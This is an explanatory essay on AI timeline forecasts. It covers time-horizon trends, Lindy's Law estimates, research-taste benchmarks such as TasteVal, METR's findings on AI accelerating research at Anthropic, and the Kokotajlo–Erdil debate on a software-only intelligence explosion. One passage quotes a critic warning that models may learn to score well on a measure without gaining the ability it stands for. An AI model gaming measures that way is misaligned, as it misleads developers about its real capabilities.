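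The horizon's growth hasn't slowed yet. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, it grew about 13-fold in 13 months, which would have taken 26 months at the old rate. If METR's old and new tasks are comparable, the acceleration has moved the horizon more than a year further ahead of the old trend since August 2025. The explanation could still be right about the cause but wrong about how long the acceleration would last. Help from AI itself may be another cause. A METR study described in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of such help.

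Williams, who is sympathetic to skeptics, thinks their best arguments concern speed and scale, not the direction of progress. The same is true of most arguments about trends bending. A trend that flattens in 2028 would delay a milestone, perhaps by decades, but AI would keep the abilities it had already gained.

### Does a new method mean a long wait?

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that advanced AI isn't necessarily far away even if Lunt and Benson-Tilsen are right that language models will never be enough, because a new method could arrive soon.

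Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. If the latest big idea is a years old, the chance that the next one of the same size takes more than t further years is

a/(a + t).

The median wait is therefore a, and the wait has a 25% chance of being at most a/3. Transformers date from 2017, so a = 9. Alexander dates modern deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, from 2010, which gives a = 16.

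| Years from 2026 | Chance of an idea as big as the transformer | Chance of an idea as big as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 9 | 50% | 36% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 50 | 85% | 76% |

Alexander thinks the actual waits will probably be shorter, because far more people now work on AI and AI will increasingly help them. Developing the idea should also be quicker. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but companies spent most of that time building up to the necessary scale, and the computers now exist.

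The rule is crude because it counts any idea of the right size, whether or not that idea supplies the missing ability. If there is only an even chance that it does, the three-year figure for a transformer-sized idea drops from 25% to about 13%. If several ideas are missing, as Benson-Tilsen believes, the figure drops much further. Some past waits were also very long. Dreyfus's nonformal problems went unsolved for half a century after researchers had simple neural networks in the 1950s, although the field then had a tiny fraction of today's money and computing power.

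Alexander also claims that extrapolating current progress may work even if language models hit a limit. He argues that companies ignore alternatives while the current method keeps improving, but that once it stops, they will try the proposals they already have until one works. Progress would then resume from where it left off, at about the same rate. This is the weakest part of the argument, because the current trend has known causes, mainly more computation and better training. If those stop working, the smoothness of past progress is no evidence of how long finding a replacement will take.

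Still, the need for a new architecture can't by itself justify Lunt's confidence. Lunt was fairly confident that there would be no superhuman coder before 2037, partly for this reason, but by Alexander's rule an idea as big as the transformer has a 55% chance of arriving by then. Most of Lunt's confidence therefore has to rest on the millionfold gap in computation, which was a guess.

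## If automated AI research sets the date, which abilities matter?

Another objection to forecasts based on a missing ability is that AI can speed up AI research without having every human ability, and can then help develop the ones it lacks. Someone who holds this view can agree with Lunt or Benson-Tilsen about what language models lack and still expect them to lack it for only a few more years.

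Demski's version relies on trial and error. If researchers can fix flaws one at a time, AI assistants that help them try more fixes should help them fix each flaw sooner. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo says that once AI does all AI research, weaknesses such as needing too much data will disappear relatively quickly. The resulting systems would learn flexibly from all sorts of experience, including on the job.

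This view also divides abilities into those that AI research requires and those it doesn't. The date then depends on when AI acquires the last of the required abilities. The objection fails if those include the creative leaps that some people think language models lack.

### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

*AI 2027* divides research into programming, which its superhuman coder can take over, and everything else. Its superhuman AI researcher does all of it as well as the best human researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. It differs from the coder mostly in research taste, the skill of choosing questions and experiments and interpreting the results.

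The team's average of 3.5 years between the two includes a 15% chance of no gap, so it implies 3.5/0.85, or about four years, if there is one. That is how long the remaining work would take people without the AI coders' help. The team then divided the time by a speedup, which it put at 5 for superhuman coders and 25 for superhuman researchers. If the speedup grows exponentially from 5 to 25 as the work proceeds, a gap of G years at the human pace takes

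G × (1 − 1/5)/(5 × ln 5) ≈ G/10 years.

Four years of work then takes about five months, which matches the scenario's interval from March to August 2027. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Gap at the human pace | Constant speedup of 2 | Constant speedup of 5 | Speedup rising from 5 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | 10 months | 5 months |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2 years | 1 year |
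| 20 years | 10 years | 4 years | 2 years |

So someone who accepts the team's speedups should expect research taste within about two years of the first superhuman coder, even if they would otherwise think it is 20 years away. But if progress depends mostly on taste, the gap between the two will be long and faster coding will do less to shorten it.

### Coding, chips and taste in later models

Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, has since built a more detailed model that replaces the superhuman coder with an "Automated Coder". The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

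The model first calculates how quickly a company can run experiments, X, from its coding labor and its computing power:

X = (αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C and L are computing power and coding labor, adjusted for diminishing returns. For labor, the adjustment is roughly a square root, so quadrupling the number of coders roughly doubles L. The weight α sets how much computing power matters relative to labor, and ρ sets how well one can replace the other. The team's median estimate for ρ is −0.155, which makes computing power and labor slight complements, so adding more of one helps less without more of the other.

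If the weights are equal and a company gets a thousand times as much coding labor but no more chips, L rises about 32-fold and the company can run experiments about 4.5 times as fast.

Taste enters the model separately, as a multiplier on how much the company learns from its experiments. The team assumes that an AI researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. It also assumes that AI taste grows steadily as models become more capable. Until recently, the rate of that growth was based on expert judgment.

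The forecasts moved much earlier during 2026. In the first quarter, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the whole team forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Team member Eli Lifland, whom thezvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, previously had a median of about 2030. The team also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

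### How much is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

The team's biggest reason for the November change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from August 12 to October 29 with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

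If so, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and by itself made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Employees reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives an average of about 12 times normal productivity for those using the most capable internal model. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence, but both figures could be right if AI speeds up only part of the work. When a share f of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole goes

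1/(1 − f + f/12)

times as fast. This equals 1.7 if f is 45%. Even if AI did that 45% instantly, the whole would go only 1.8 times as fast, because the other 55% would still take as long as before.

METR (2026) had already examined a similar puzzle in July, when researchers at Anthropic were producing eight times as much code as before. One explanation was that AI had made coding at least 23 times faster, but the extra code was of limited use without more of the other work. Another was that coding had sped up much less and extra code was more valuable. The amount of code was consistent with both explanations.

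METR lists reasons why the acceleration might be smaller than it looks. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and is not confident. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

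The findings support the first half of the research-automation objection, since AI with serious gaps is apparently already speeding up AI research, but they support the second half less. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, not by working on its own. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

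### Measuring research taste

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them when someone else has chosen the problem. They wrote eight new AI research tasks and kept them secret. In an example task that they published but did not use in the test, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and has to pick the 500 million that will train the best small language model.

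To separate taste from programming, the model being tested only describes experiments. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the results. The tested model then proposes another experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same AI coder and limits but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard.

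The main measure compares how much computation the best expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model gets a 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per run on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

The rate of improvement depends heavily on which measure one uses:

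| Measure | Doubling time before December 2025 | Doubling time since then |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency in using computation | 14 months | 3 months |
| Final score, however long it took | 14.6 months | 14.6 months |

Both can be true if scores rise slowly near the expert level. Suppose an expert reaches 90 points after 20 hours and 92 after 40. A model that scores two points higher at each stage reaches 92 after 20 hours, so a two-point gain counts as a doubling of efficiency. That gain is valuable to a company short of chips, but it is weaker evidence that the model could solve a problem that experts can't.

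Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. An AI judge searched the literature for the methods in 540 final submissions and sorted them by how far they departed from published work. It found no major component that was missing from the literature, either in those submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts didn't invent any either. Of their submissions, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined known components and 8% modified one. The test therefore can't show that people are better at having new ideas, so it doesn't support Benson-Tilsen, as the AI results alone might suggest. It does show that a model can outdo experts at this kind of research without new ideas.

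Models were still worse than the experts at some things. The strongest people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. In a separate test, models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Since GPT-4 Turbo, models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and on the present trend they would close 90% of it only in 2030. Predicting results is part of taste, because a researcher who knows what an experiment will show need not run it. This ability seems to be improving much more slowly than overall efficiency.

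The tasks are also tidier than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts never attempted these versions, so their performance might have dropped too.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model to see how it would change the forecast. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance that improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues and applies to research on far larger systems, and that the parts of taste they did not test improve just as quickly.

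### Choosing the problem

The most important part they left out is choosing what to work on, and models seem to do worse at that. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with papers that human researchers published in four areas of AI. The proposals fell well short of the papers, more because the agents failed to turn general directions into the approaches people went on to pursue than because they missed the directions. But an excellent idea that nobody else had would also score poorly, so the test measures agreement with the field more than the worth of the ideas.

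Anthropic built a test of a related skill, judging proposals for AI safety research. People often disagree about such proposals, so the test uses cases where experienced researchers agree, and a model scores well by making the same choices they did. This test also measures agreement with people rather than how well the projects turned out.

On present evidence, models have overtaken experts at designing experiments, at least on small tasks, but not at choosing problems. This suggests that the two abilities are separable, but it does not yet show that they are improving at different rates. Only TasteVal covers several years of models, so nobody knows whether models will take one year or ten to catch up with experts at choosing problems.

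### Is AI research like mathematics?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI may not need to be good at choosing problems. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13 he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and he expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

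Patel accepts that AI's mathematical successes have mostly come on well-defined problems. He quotes a recent essay in which Ord finds very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem anyway. He thinks the weakness Ord describes matters in mathematics, where people want to understand things and value a theory more than a long list of answers. AI companies care less about understanding than about finding a recipe that trains a better model, and most progress in deep learning has needed little new theory.

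Patel's main example is the transformer. Before 2017, many researchers already saw attention as a way to carry information across long texts and to do more of the training in parallel. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a tireless system that tried combinations of known ideas might have found it. But the example also counts against Patel, because able people had the ingredients for two years without combining them. Choosing which combination to try was evidently difficult. Many others would have looked as promising in 2015, and testing each one would have used scarce computing power.

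A critic on X, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work. Once researchers reward a measure, models may learn to score well on it without gaining the ability it stands for. Patel answered that AI research already has good general measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Others would be how quickly it masters a new game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also pointed out that researchers developed the transformer for translation, and reasoning models for mathematics and programming, but both proved useful much more widely.

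This is a good reply for improvements that spread by themselves. It is weaker for abilities that have resisted general progress, such as learning on the job over months, where a good test takes months to run. A measure may also do little to guide research. With the last of Patel's proposed measures, a company could tell whether its model had discovered general relativity, but the score would stay at zero until it did, so researchers couldn't use it to learn which change would help.

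Wu also objected that progress depends on data, which experts in each field may have to supply. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers do both without expertise in other fields, so an AI that automates their work could also improve the data.

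### Short tasks and harder ideas

One reason for doubt is that AI still reliably completes only short pieces of real research work. Naam estimates that AI had an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes on tasks assigned by OpenAI staff, far below the figure from benchmarks. AI could still double the speed of research, because completing many short pieces can save a researcher a lot of time. Full automation within months seems less likely, since someone still has to divide up the work and notice when a piece has gone wrong.

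Progress could also slow because the easy discoveries come first. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. AI research could still accelerate under these conditions if each advance speeds up research by more than it raises the cost of the next one. Suppose every advance doubles the speed of research and the first takes 12 months:

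| Work needed for each advance | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much as for the last | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 3 times as much as for the last | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 41 months |

Nobody knows which row is closer to the truth. Jaffe and Sherburn apply their results to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which progress sustains itself if each point on Epoch AI's index raises research effort by about 17%. Cunningham's team estimated the figure at about 9%, leaving out research taste. Under the faster TasteVal trend, better taste adds about 16% per point to the effective computing power for experiments. This is enough for self-sustaining progress under most of the model's assumptions, but only if AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still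 goes to human researchers, it is enough only under the more favorable half of the assumptions, and only if experiments take no more than about 30% of the budget. In this model, the last tasks that people keep could determine whether progress becomes self-sustaining.

### Limits on computing power and time

Some limits on AI research have nothing to do with thinking. A company has a fixed number of chips at any moment, and a large training run takes weeks or months however clever its designers are. These limits matter less in mathematics. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes could all reason at once and check a step with almost no compute, but 10,000 AI researchers with good ideas for training runs would have to share the same chips.

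Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with four weeks for thinking and programming followed by six weeks of experiments.

| Change | Thinking and programming | Experiments | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | 1 |
| Think and program ten times faster | 0.4 weeks | 6 weeks | 6.4 weeks | 1.6 |
| Choose experiments twice as well | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 7 weeks | 1.4 |
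| Do both | 0.4 weeks | 3 weeks | 3.4 weeks | 2.9 |
| Think ten times faster and choose ten times as well | 0.4 weeks | 0.6 weeks | 1 week | 10 |

Faster programming soon stops helping, because it doesn't shorten the six weeks of experiments. Better research taste can shorten those too, because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. Research taste therefore has the most effect on how much a chip shortage slows progress. But if the project has to end with a full-scale run that takes a month, it will take at least a month however good the researcher's taste is.

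Forecasters should treat these two kinds of limit separately because different events would remove them. A new training method might give AI systems research taste within a year. Adding chips requires factories, power stations and money, which AI research alone can't provide quickly. Better algorithms can still get more out of the chips a company already has.

### What Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about

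In the debate that Patel hosted on November 27, 2026, Kokotajlo's opponent was Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The two were closer than their reputations suggest:

| | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% | About 20% |
| Automation | AI research fully automated in 2027, slightly more likely than not | Median of 2040 for full automation |
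| Expected in 2027 | Superintelligence | AI that can beat any video game on Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed |

Erdil says the main difference from earlier forecasts is over a "software-only singularity", in which AI makes better and better use of a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Each improvement helps produce the next, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to give this much more than a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years. Erdil's late dates do not depend on AI lacking a particular kind of thinking. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game store, within about a year, which would require learning many unfamiliar games, some of them long and complicated.

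The same disagreement can look like one about abilities. Suppose both men gave a 75% chance that AI will do all of AI research before 2029, and thought an explosion required this. Erdil's 20% would then imply a 27% chance of an explosion if research is automated, and Kokotajlo's 50% would imply at least 67%. Research taste is the ability that matters most to this difference, because it determines how much AI can learn from a limited number of experiments. They also seem to disagree about whether AI research can quickly produce models that learn from less data, which would make the limited supply of real-world data less important.

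METR's finding that faster growth in computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration is some evidence for Kokotajlo's view. But Anthropic's computing power was still growing during that year, so the finding does not show what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed amount. A company could test this by giving a group of AI agents a fixed number of chips for a year, replacing the agents whenever a better model became available, and recording whether their discoveries sped up or slowed down.
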